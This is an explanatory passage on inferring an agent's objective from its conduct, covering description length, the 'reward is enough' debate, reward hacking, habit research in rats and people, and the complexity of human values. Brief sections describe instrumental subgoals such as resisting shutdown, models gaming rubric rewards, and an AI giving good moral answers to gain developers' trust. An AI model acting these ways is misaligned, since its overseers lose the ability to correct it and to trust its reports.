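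Braitenberg concluded that it is much harder to guess a mechanism from behaviour than to build one that behaves that way. He called this the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention", according to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a programmer's introduction to a simulator. Shalizi, in a review of Braitenberg's book, finds the law somewhat encouraging, because nature's mechanisms may also be simpler than they look. However, a vehicle that imitates fear with two wires does not show that a frightened animal works that way.

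### A limit on the length of conduct

Description length makes Simon's point precise. Suppose that an agent's conduct follows from its objective, its planner and its environment. One program can contain a description of all three, followed by an instruction to run them together and print what the agent does. The shortest description of the conduct can't be longer than this program, so

length of conduct ≤ length of objective + length of planner + length of environment + a small constant.

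The constant covers the final instruction. The program also has to specify how many steps to print, which takes only about 20 bits even for a million steps. If chance plays a part, the program must also list the random outcomes, which can make it much longer.

Chess has a simple objective, which scores a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Suppose that this objective takes 500 bits to write as a program, the rules of the game take 10,000 and a method of searching for good moves takes 5,000. A program combining all three plays a million games against itself, using a fixed rule to vary the openings. If each game lasts 80 moves, counting both sides, and each move takes 5 bits to write down, the full record is 400 million bits long. A program of little more than 15,500 bits can print that whole record. Most of what books about good play explain also follows from the rules and the aim of winning.

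The limit is weaker against human opponents, because they are part of the environment and their moves may take many bits to describe. It is weaker still for a language model, because an enormous amount of human writing shaped its planner.

### Length of description and time of computation

A program that searched every possible game of chess to the end would be short and would play perfectly, but no computer could finish running it. Description length does not measure running time. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* (Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér, 2023) therefore also uses *logical depth*, a measure proposed by the physicist Charles Bennett, which is roughly the time needed to produce something from its shortest description.

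| Record | Shortest description | Time to produce it from that description |
|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Short | Short |
| A million coin tosses | Long | Short |
| A million moves of perfect chess | Short | Extremely long |

Practical chess programs store more information so they can choose moves faster. A trained network, for example, may contain millions of numbers and choose a good move almost at once. But if it learned only by playing itself, a short program could reproduce all those numbers by repeating the training.

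Conduct that takes many steps to compute from a short objective can easily look as if it came from a long one. The digits of π look patternless, and as Zenil and colleagues point out, ordinary compression software can't detect that a short program generates them. No method can calculate the shortest description of every record, and failing to find a short description doesn't prove that none exists. An observer who can make no sense of an agent's conduct therefore hasn't shown that the agent has a long objective.

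### Where the complications come from

Much of the variety in conduct comes from the surroundings. Seth's *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* gives the example of a cricketer running to catch a ball. If the player runs so that the tangent of their angle of gaze changes at a constant rate, they will reach the ball before it lands. The same rule produces different runs because the ball's flight is different each time.

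Zenil and colleagues' results partly support Simon. When rats faced a competitor, the complexity of their behaviour ended up matching the competitor's. Ant scouts took an average of 78 seconds to tell other ants about a route of five right turns, but 150 seconds for one irregular mixture of five turns, although their aim was no more complicated. The records of the ants' turns were very short, however, and estimates of description length for short records depend heavily on the choice of programming language. Fruit flies fit Simon's hypothesis less well. In featureless surroundings, their flight still had a structure that a common model of random movement did not explain, and this presumably came from the flies themselves.

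*Search* also makes a program's behaviour more complicated. A chess program may give away its queen because it has found a forced checkmate three moves later. Someone who doesn't see the checkmate may think that the program has blundered or dislikes queens. Nothing in the objective concerns queens, and the sacrifice is right only because of where the pieces stand.

An agent that plans far enough ahead may also adopt *instrumental subgoals*, which it pursues only because they help it achieve something else. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, argued that many different final goals lead to the same few subgoals. These include gathering resources, staying in operation, becoming more capable and preventing changes to the final goal.

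#### Pebbles, metal and money

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, imagine an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to study the tides, persuade people to help, quarry stone or set up a company.

Suppose the agent can collect one pebble a day by hand, or spend 100 days gathering metal and building a machine that then collects ten a day. Over 1,000 days, it would get 1,000 pebbles by hand and 9,000 with the machine. If it builds the machine, it collects no pebbles for the first 100 days. An observer who watched only those days would probably conclude that it wanted metal. An agent that wanted feathers, and could build a feather-collecting machine on the same terms, would behave the same way during those days.

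Giving the agent less time would help to tell a subgoal from a final goal. If it has only 110 days, building the machine leaves ten days for collecting and yields 100 pebbles, ten fewer than it could collect by hand. An agent that wants pebbles will therefore leave the metal alone, while one that wants metal will go on gathering it. Other subgoals allow similar tests:

| What the agent does | What it seems to want | What it would do if it only wanted pebbles |
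|---|---|---|
| Saves money | Wealth | Spend everything on a good quarry |
| Recruits helpers | Company | Dismiss them once machines are cheaper |
| Studies the tides | Knowledge | Stop when further study no longer adds pebbles |
| Resists being switched off | Survival | Accept it if its replacement would collect more |

Like the CoinRun tests, these can mislead an observer if the agent has false beliefs about its situation. The example also shows that the subgoals depend on how far ahead the agent plans and on whether the preparation yields more pebbles in the end. An agent that wanted just one pebble would have little reason to build anything.

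### The argument that reward is enough

Silver and colleagues argue that a single simple reward could be enough to produce intelligence as a whole. Their argument has five steps:

1. A reward that an agent accumulates over time can represent a wide variety of goals.
2. The natural world, and any environment as rich, is so complicated that an agent needs many abilities to earn a high reward there, including perception, memory, language and social skill.
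3. An agent that maximises its reward in such an environment must therefore have those abilities, even if the reward doesn't mention them.
4. An agent that keeps learning by trial and error how to earn more reward will acquire whatever abilities its environment repeatedly demands.
5. A powerful enough learner in a rich enough environment could therefore reach general intelligence.

Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff so that other squirrels don't steal them. Silver and colleagues think that maximising many other rewards would require much the same abilities, so the choice of reward may matter little. This is a stronger claim than the trivial one that someone could write a reward specifically for any given behaviour.

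Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go with a reward of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and nothing before the end. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned all of these together and discovered new openings. The same method worked for chess. This is good evidence that one short objective can produce many skills, but only in games, which they acknowledge are far narrower than the natural world.

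In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Roitblat objects that the hypothesis is almost too vague to mean anything, and that its authors repeat it instead of supporting it. He is too hard on the AlphaZero evidence, but the third step is indeed true almost by definition. If earning a high reward requires an ability, any agent that earns one has that ability. The argument therefore depends mainly on what environments require and what agents manage to learn.

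#### When the reward has a cheaper source

An environment may not require the ability its designers intended. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines rewards that add up points for separate features of a medical answer. Reminding a patient to drink water can earn as many points as correctly judging how urgently the patient needs care, and it is far easier for a model. In tests on answers to 300 clinical cases, naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward considerably, while rewording an answer raised it by only about one point. Training a model to maximise such a reward does not push it to learn clinical reasoning first. Silver and colleagues could reply that an environment with real patients, who recover or don't, would be much more demanding. They would probably be right, but then the choice of reward matters more than they suggest.

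Agents can also settle for less than the best even when the environment does demand an ability. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents that could earn reward by relieving simulated needs. The total they could earn this way had a strict limit, and solving the task was the best policy at every setting the researchers checked. The agents still relieved their needs and left the task unsolved. A modest penalty for resetting the needs fixed the problem. The experiment covered only two tasks and one learning algorithm, but it shows that a reward function's best policy can be a poor guide to what an agent learns.

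#### When the reward is too rare

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) explains that an agent that hasn't yet received a reward has nothing to learn from, so it keeps acting at random. If it must choose correctly among four actions 20 times in a row before it gets any reward, a random attempt succeeds about once in a trillion tries. A beginner learning chess by playing against itself gets rewards more easily, because one side wins every game that isn't drawn.

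Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how long learning will take. They note that agents can also learn from other signals, for instance by predicting what they will observe next. Designers can add hints, as in potential shaping, but each hint makes the reward function longer, so a simple objective that works in principle may need a complicated reward in practice.

#### When one reward cannot express the goal

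*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable reward function if the reward can depend only on the present step. For example, a worker who alternates between two benches might have to use the hammer at one and the saw at the other, with either bench allowed to be the one for the hammer. The worker's total reward is the sum of the rewards at the two benches. If both correct arrangements earn 10, then the two wrong ones, using the hammer at both benches or the saw at both, must earn 20 between them, because they are made up of the same four rewards. At least one wrong arrangement therefore earns at least as much as a correct one.

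A reward that depends on which tool the worker used last would solve this. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) show that some reward can represent any preferences that meet the four standard conditions of expected utility theory, but that reward may have to depend on the agent's entire history. They distinguish the question of which goals a reward can express from Silver and colleagues' claim about intelligence. An agent might become highly intelligent by pursuing a goal that a reward can express, even if no reward can express some other goals.

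Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to compressing several aims into one number. Suppose a robot can score 10 for speed and 0 for safety, 0 for speed and 10 for safety, or 4 for each. No weighted average makes the third option best, because it always averages 4 and one of the other two always averages at least 5. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that having several drives does not by itself rule out a single reward, since a fixed function can combine them. For example, using the lower of the robot's two scores as its reward would favour the third option.

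Vamplew and colleagues' point about adaptability is harder to answer. If someone decides that safety now matters more, a robot trained only on a combined score for speed and safety has to learn again from experience, while one that has tracked the two separately can adjust almost at once.

### Working back from conduct to objective

Complicated behaviour does not show that an objective is complicated, because a simple objective can also produce it. This applies to people too. *Complexity of value*, on the LessWrong Wiki, says that a few simple rules cannot sum up human values. That may be true, but complicated human behaviour is not enough to establish it.

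An observer can sometimes show that some part of an agent needs a long description. If the two-room robot follows a sequence of moves that has no short description, the complexity must come from the robot or from chance, because the two rooms are too simple to account for it. But the complexity could be in the robot's planner instead of its objective, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about simplicity shows that the total description length does not determine how much belongs to each.

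Intricate conduct does not show that a system has a simple objective, because simple rules can produce it without one. Langton's ant, named after the computer scientist Christopher Langton, is a point that moves on an endless grid of squares, all white at the start. At each step it turns right on a white square or left on a black one, changes the square's colour and moves forward. For about 10,000 steps it leaves an irregular blot, and then it repeats a cycle of 104 steps that carries it away along a diagonal forever.

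The ant's rules contain no destination, though someone who saw it set off along its diagonal path might think it had finally worked out where to go. Changing the colours of a few squares might seem to confirm this impression, because the ant would probably end up making the same kind of path again. It has done so from every finite pattern of black squares that people have tried, although nobody has proved that it always will. Reaching the same result despite interference is often good evidence of a goal, but here two rules about turning are enough to produce it.

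A set of separate rules can also look like one objective. Seth describes how the zoologist Konrad Lorenz grouped a mother duck's behaviours towards her ducklings as parenting, then later found that quite different stimuli triggered each one. The behaviours seemed related to the person watching because they all involved the duckling. "She is looking after her young" is still a useful summary, and it passes Bennett's test of unifying movements that otherwise have little in common, but it does not show that the duck has a single goal of looking after her young.

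Dull conduct is also poor evidence of a simple objective. Imagine a robot guard whose objective assigns different values to 10,000 kinds of emergency. It spends a year standing by the door of a warehouse where nothing happens. A robot whose only objective was to stand by the door would have behaved the same way. Abel and colleagues note that no reward function can give one policy more reward than another if the two differ only in a situation the agent never reaches. Similarly, a year without a flood gives no evidence of what the guard would save from one. A tester could stage each of the 10,000 emergencies in turn, but the guard may have to choose between two that happen at once, and there are almost 50 million such pairs.

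## The several sources of human motivation

The mother duck's care for her ducklings was a set of separate responses, and human action also seems to have several sources. Psychologists commonly distinguish three. Reflexes draw people towards signs of reward and make them hold back from signs of harm. Habits lead people to repeat what worked before in the same situation. When people plan, they choose an action for the outcome they expect.

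Someone who buys popcorn at the cinema may be responding to the smell, doing what she always does there, or making sure she won't be hungry during the film. These motives usually lead to the same purchase, so to tell them apart, researchers have to set up situations in which they conflict.

### Habits and plans

A researcher can tell a habit from a plan by making the outcome unappealing and seeing whether the behaviour stops. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats averse to the food they had worked for and the others averse to the free food. When all the rats could press the lever again, this time without getting any food, those averse to the food they had worked for pressed less.

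The lever delivered nothing in this last stage, so the rats could not learn by pressing it that it now brought something nasty. They had to combine their knowledge that the lever gave this food with their knowledge that the food was now bad. A rat acting purely from habit would have pressed as before. Adams found such rats in a follow-up the next year. Rats trained for 100 rewarded presses pressed less once he had spoiled the food, but rats trained for 500 pressed just as much as those whose food was still good. An observer who assumed that the rats trained for 500 presses were rational would conclude that they still wanted the food.

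When a reward loses its value, an animal can even cut back on one of the actions that lead to it but not another. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. They then let the rats drink the sugar water and gave them an injection that made them ill, half of them straight away and the rest six hours later. The next day, with no sugar water on offer, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, rats cut back on the first action only if they had tasted the sugar water again after being ill.

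#### Attempts to train habits in people

Researchers have found it much harder to turn people's plans into habits. In 2009, Tricomi and others had 31 people press keys for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they wanted no more. Those who had practised for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those who had practised for three days kept going. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to get a similar result, two of them close copies of the 2009 experiment:

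| People | Task | Less practice | More practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press a pedal to avoid shocks | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| 72 | Press a pedal to avoid loud noises | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| 43 | Press keys for tokens | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| 64 | Press keys for snacks | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses |
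| 51 | Press keys for snacks | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses |

More practice did not reliably make people persist in any of the five experiments. In the first, a signal on one side of a screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. People's responses to that wrist's signal fell by 74 per cent on average, while their responses to the other signal fell by 2 per cent. Extra practice made no significant difference.

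Two other teams that failed to reproduce the 2009 result suggested that one day of practice had already made most people's pressing habitual, so more could add little. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, that people who are full may keep pressing because they want snacks for later or are bored. The researchers therefore replaced the snacks with diamonds and gold bars worth money, then told players that one of the two would now cost them money. This time, 71 of 107 people clearly changed their behaviour, including 40 of the 52 who had practised for three days but only 31 of the 55 who had practised for one.

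If one day were enough to form a strong habit, most people in both groups should have persisted. However, the blunt announcement may have prompted people to stop and think, so the result is better evidence about this laboratory task than about habits in daily life. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, report that another standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, has not worked in people either.

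Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, had more success by moving the experiment onto people's phones. Players could open a game whenever they liked and pay a small fee to dig for gold, which was worth real money. A message on the third day for some players, and the tenth for others, said that their warehouse was full, so any more gold they found that day would be worthless. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that visits fell by about 88 per cent after the short training, but by only 77 and 72 per cent in the two groups with long training. A score for each person's flexibility did not confirm this difference, averaging 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long.

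Habits are easier to detect when people have to act quickly. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes people who had learned two sets of responses and practised one of them more. Those with the most practice favoured the familiar set when they answered within about a second, but hardly did so when they took 2.5 to 3 seconds. Their habits seem to have been present all along but usually overridden by slower planning. An observer who records only quick responses could therefore infer a different objective from one who records slow ones, even though the person wants the same things.

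Real habits may also take longer to form than a laboratory study allows. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form one. They also cite an experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room.

### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that separates planning from repeating whatever was rewarded. In each round, a person chooses between two pictures. Each picture leads to one pair of new pictures 70 per cent of the time and to a different pair 30 per cent of the time. The person then picks one picture from that pair for a chance to win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so people have to keep learning.

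Suppose the left picture usually leads to a green pair and the right one to a blue pair. A person picks left, happens to get the blue pair, and wins. If she simply repeats rewarded choices, she will pick left again. If she plans, she is more likely to pick right, since that is the usual way to the blue pair. *Active inference and the two-step task* explains how these patterns allow researchers to tell the strategies apart:

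| Last round | Repeating what was rewarded | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pair, won | Same picture | Same picture |
| Usual pair, lost | Other picture | Other picture |
| Unusual pair, won | Same picture | Other picture |
| Unusual pair, lost | Other picture | Same picture |

Daw and colleagues found that people's choices showed both influences. They had expected brain scans to show that activity in the ventral striatum, an area involved in learning from reward, reflected only the simpler strategy, but it reflected both, in proportions that matched people's choices. The two strategies can therefore be told apart in behaviour, but they may not belong to separate parts of the brain.

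The task may also make people look worse at planning than they are. According to simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, planning earns no more money in it. The chances of winning stay between 25 and 75 per cent, so even in the most extreme case, with the blue pair at 75 per cent and the green pair at 25, picking right would win 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60 per cent of the time and picking left 40 per cent. The difference is usually much smaller, so people have little reason to make the effort to plan.

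Repeating rewarded choices in the two-step task may not be the same as having a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people who planned more in the task also adapted better when an outcome lost its value. How much people relied on repeating rewarded choices was unrelated to how well they adapted.

### When reflexes get in the way

Reflexes can conflict with what a person has learned to do. *Pavlovian impatience* describes a rigid tendency to approach when something signals a reward and to withdraw when something signals a punishment. Researchers study it with tasks in which the right response is sometimes to press a button ("go") and sometimes to do nothing ("no-go"):

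| | Correct response: press | Correct response: do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| To win a reward | Reflex helps | Reflex gets in the way |
| To avoid a punishment | Reflex gets in the way | Reflex helps |

Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, studied how people learn whether to act or hold back to win rewards and avoid punishments. In a later version of the task, described in *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood*, people see eight pictures 40 times each. A green frame means they can win a reward, and a red frame means they must avoid a punishment. They must learn by trial and error whether to press, and 20 per cent of the feedback is misleading.

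In an experiment reported in *Pupil dilation reflects effortful action invigoration in overcoming aversive Pavlovian biases*, people saw pictures that called for either pressing a button or doing nothing. They pressed more often when a reward was at stake than when a punishment was, although pressing was no more likely to be right. This is evidence that the prospect of a reward triggers pressing by reflex. People also responded correctly to 82 per cent of the pictures that called for a press and 69 per cent of those that called for doing nothing, but that gap alone might only reflect a general preference for pressing. Such a reflex can make people lose a reward they still want, because they press when they should do nothing.

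Reflexes, habits and plans could all serve a single objective, with the quicker methods making more mistakes. In terms of planners and rewards, these experiments show that people have a complicated planner, but not that the reward behind it is complicated or that there is more than one.

### Rewards that depend on the body

A glass of water is worth a great deal to a thirsty person and nothing to someone who has just drunk two litres. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, account for this by defining reward as the satisfaction of a bodily need. The body has an ideal level for each of several quantities, such as water and glucose. The *drive* is, as *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* puts it, the distance between the body's present state and that ideal:

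D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the present level of the first quantity, h₁* is its ideal level, and n and m are constants that determine how quickly the drive grows. The reward for eating or drinking something is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D before − D after.

Suppose that n is 4 and m is 2. An animal that is 4 units short of water and has no other needs has a drive of √(4⁴) = 16. A drink of one unit brings this down to √(3⁴) = 9, so the reward is 7. The same drink has a different value in other states:

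| Short of water by | Short of food by | Reward for one unit of water |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 |

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that seeks rewards of this kind is also keeping its body stable. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards add up to

D₀ − 0.1 × (D₁ + 0.9 D₂ + 0.81 D₃ + …),

where D₀ is the drive at the start and the later terms are the drives after each step. The animal cannot change D₀, so it does best by keeping the later drives small. Unlike in potential shaping, the later terms do not cancel, because the reward does not multiply each new drive by 0.9.

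An observer who sees what the animal drinks, but not how thirsty it is, may think that its preferences keep changing. If the observer treats the animal's bodily needs as part of the state, one fixed reward function can explain all of its choices, with the reward for water depending on thirst.

Keramati and Gutkin's formula does not obviously cover everything that people find rewarding, because it is hard to say what the ideal level of music or gossip would be. Even with food, the timing is complicated, because animals also look for nutrients before they urgently need them, as *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* points out. Under the formula, an animal that can predict its future drives has a reason to do this, but only if it has learned, or was born knowing, what will meet the need.

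### Wanting and liking

People usually want what they enjoy, but wanting and enjoying can occur separately. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues measured enjoyment in rats by their facial expressions, since rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. When the researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains, those rats stopped eating and would have starved without help. Yet they still licked their lips as usual when someone put sugar in their mouths, so they seemed to like the food without wanting it.

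Wanting can also increase without any increase in enjoyment. Mice with a mutation that raises dopamine levels ran more eagerly towards a sweet reward than ordinary mice, but their faces showed no sign of enjoying it more. Berridge and Terry Robinson propose that something similar happens in addiction, where people may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before, or less.

In another experiment, Berridge and Mike Robinson taught rats that when a metal lever appeared, they would get a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth. The rats learned to shrink away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies urgently need salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, although nothing they enjoyed had ever followed it.

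A facial expression is only indirect evidence of pleasure, and these results come mostly from rodents. If they apply to people, however, an inferred reward function could represent at least two things: what a person wants and what gives them pleasure. Choices mainly reveal what a person wants at the time, so a system that used an addict's choices to infer what would please them could end up supplying the drug.

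### What evolution selected for

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves in later generations. This criterion is fairly simple, but people do not generally try to meet it. They want food, warmth, sex, company, respect and the safety of their children, and they learn to want money, titles and football trophies. Many use contraception to have sex without conceiving. Some choose artificially sweetened drinks, which satisfy a taste for sugar but provide almost none of its energy.

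One reason for this arrangement is that reproductive success would be a very poor learning signal. A person would have to wait decades to count her grandchildren, and could not tell which of her thousands of past decisions had helped. Hunger, pain and affection give feedback within seconds. In the environments where they evolved, they usually encouraged behaviour that helped survival and reproduction, so selection could favour them even though no ancestor knew about genes.

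Hubinger and colleagues' terms fit this case well, though not exactly. Reproduction corresponds to the training objective, and people's drives and values correspond to the learned objective. But selection changes genes, which build a brain that then does most of its learning during one lifetime, whereas training a neural network adjusts the network itself. A person's childhood may therefore be a better comparison for training. In that comparison, the innate drives are the reward, and the question is which adult values they produce.

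### How much information human values contain

The *complexity of value* thesis holds that an AI's preferences would need to contain a large amount of information if it had to act rightly without learning anything more from people after its makers finished it. The LessWrong Wiki's article on the thesis was written mainly by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk.

The article starts from a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. It then tests whether people want freedom only because it makes them happy, by considering other ways to produce that happiness. An AI that could only nudge people's lives might make them happier by giving them more freedom. One with enough power could produce far more happiness by building a huge number of brains fixed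 at maximum pleasure, with no freedom at all. If people would object to that, they value freedom for more than the happiness it brings.

The thesis combines three claims:

1. Human values consist of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates.
2. Attempts to compress them into an elegant principle, such as maximising pleasure, will fail.
3. Small omissions can be disastrous. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description of a good life might achieve none of its value instead of 95 per cent. For example, it might know everything about a good life except that somebody has to be conscious to live it.

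The article supports the second claim by pointing out that most strings of 1,000 bytes cannot be compressed. There are 2^8000 such strings but fewer than 2^7921 programs of 990 bytes or less, so fewer than one string in 2^79 can be shortened by even ten bytes. This is a far smaller share than the article's own cautious figure of one in 1,024. But the calculation applies to strings picked at random, and human values were not picked that way. Like the digits of π, they might come from a short program and still look patternless. The argument is a good reason to distrust the next one-line theory of value, but it only weakly supports the claim that human values have no short description.

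The article acknowledges one way human motivations might have a short description. A simple program could rerun evolution, discarding billions of intelligent species until it found one much like ours. This would take an absurd amount of computing power and cause immense suffering, so the thesis only rules out short descriptions that would be practical and ethical to use.

#### Innate drives and learning

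In a second account, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, explains how complicated values could grow from a smaller set of drives. He divides the brain into two parts. One part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the drives, which the genes specify. The other, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns throughout life from rewards that the drives supply.

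*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, starts from similar premises. It holds that a person's values are made up of learned influences on decisions, or "shards", which grew out of past rewards and become active in situations like those that produced them. A toddler who enjoys juice first learns to reach for a cup in front of her, then to ask for juice, then to remember where her parents keep it. In time she can be said to value juice, although her genes don't specify it.

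This account is compatible with much of Yudkowsky's. By the same reasoning that limits the length of an agent's conduct, a short description of the drives does not make the adult's values short, because a lifetime of experience may add an enormous amount of information. The accounts differ more in what they lead us to expect:

| Question | Complexity of value | Drives plus learning |
|---|---|---|
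| Could one page of code state what adults value? | No | Probably not, though a short program might state the drives |
| How much would the same child's values change in a different world? | No clear prediction | A great deal, except where the drives hold them steady |
| How could someone build an AI with human values? | Give it a large amount of information about them | Perhaps give it similar drives and a similar upbringing |
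| What happens if a small part is missing? | Nearly all the value may be lost | It depends on whether the part is a drive or something learned |

#### Evidence for each account

Learned values are easy to find. Nobody is born wanting to collect stamps, and people who hated coffee as children can come to love it. Widespread agreement on the values in Frankena's list is weaker evidence about where values come from, because it could result from shared drives, from problems that all human societies face, or from a large shared store of innate values.

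The size of the genome limits how much of human motivation can be innate. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genes cannot specify each one, and learning must supply much of the detail. Still, 750 megabytes would leave room for many thousands of drives. The limit therefore shows that adult values are partly learned, but not that the innate part is small.

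The salt-starved rats are better evidence about how the sources of motivation interact, which is why Byrnes has written about them. Their past experience of the lever was entirely bad, so if values came only from past rewards, they should have kept avoiding it. Instead, they approached it immediately, without further practice, because an innate need had changed the value of something they had learned about. This counts against a simple version of shard theory and fits better with Byrnes's picture, in which innate drives can act on what the rest of the brain predicts. Shard theorists could reply that approaching the lever was a reflex and not a value.

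Language models also provide evidence in this debate, though it is weaker than it may seem. Yudkowsky predicts that an AI trained to behave well on some moral problems may fail on very different ones because morality, unlike factual reasoning, has no simple core that carries over. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4's sensible answers to moral questions counted against earlier fears about how hard it would be to specify human values. But the models had learned from a vast amount of human writing, so their success is compatible with the claim that values contain a great deal of information. It shows that a machine can learn much of that information from text, but not that the machine will act on those values. Yudkowsky warns that a capable AI may give good moral answers because they make its developers trust it.

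The claim that small omissions are disastrous is the most doubtful of the three. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has questioned it by comparing values with faces. Human faces are also complicated, and a drawing of one without a nose looks badly wrong, but programs that learn from photographs produce convincing faces and rarely leave out the nose. People's values differ in many small ways too, yet few people would consider a world arranged by a decent stranger worthless. Neither comparison settles the matter, because nobody is searching as hard as they can for a face that exploits the program's mistakes, and no stranger has ever had the power to rearrange the world completely.

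## Whether human aims fit one objective function

One objective function could in principle contain all human values, however complicated, because even a list of a million unrelated scores is a single function. Inconsistent preferences would prevent this, and a theorem from the 1940s gives the exact conditions that preferences must meet to fit one function.

### The expected utility theorem

John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, studied agents that choose between *lotteries*. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a certain outcome is a lottery with a probability of 1. Their theorem concerns preferences that satisfy four conditions, or *axioms*, which Bowling and colleagues illustrate with apples, bananas and chocolate:

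| Axiom | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries, even if she is indifferent between them | She would rather have the apple, or the banana, or does not mind which |
| Transitivity | Her preferences do not go round in a circle | If she prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate, she prefers apples to chocolate |
| Continuity | If one option lies between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as it | Some chance of an apple, with chocolate otherwise, is as good as a banana |
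| Independence | Adding the same chance of something else to two options does not change which she prefers | If she prefers apples to bananas, she prefers "heads apple, tails chocolate" to "heads banana, tails chocolate" |

According to the theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if, for some utility function, they rank every lottery by its *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

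We can use the continuity axiom to find this function. We can give an apple a utility of 1 and chocolate a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a banana and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of an apple and a 30 per cent chance of chocolate, a banana has a utility of 0.7. We can then predict that she will prefer the gamble to a banana if the chance of an apple rises to 80 per cent. We can choose any zero and unit, so utilities of 5 for chocolate, 12 for a banana and 15 for an apple would represent the same preferences. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare utilities to the words of a language. A utility of 7 means nothing by itself, and two functions mean the same thing if they express the same preferences, just as two sentences can describe the same event.

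An agent who satisfies the axioms therefore chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. She need not calculate anything, and her utility need not measure pleasure or self-interest. She may also dislike risk. If nothing has a utility of 0 and £40 gives her more than half the utility of £100, she will prefer £40 for certain to an even chance of £100 or nothing.

### Where people depart from the axioms

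The best-known departure concerns independence. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices between gambles, which people now usually present in dollars. Suppose that someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets, with these prizes in millions:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

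Many people choose A, the certain million, over B. Many of the same people choose D over C, since an 11 per cent chance of winning feels much like a 10 per cent chance and D's prize is five times as large. But A differs from B exactly as C differs from D. The two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option a person takes.

No utility function for money fits both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, choosing A over B means that 0.11 × u(1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u(5 million). Choosing D over C means the opposite.

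Bowling and colleagues reply to such findings that a person's goals are distinct from the behaviour with which she pursues them, so she may have perfectly consistent aims and still choose badly. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, chose A and D, then listed the prizes for each ticket and decided that he had made a mistake. But some people keep to A and D even after hearing the argument. Anyone who calls that a mistake is making what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

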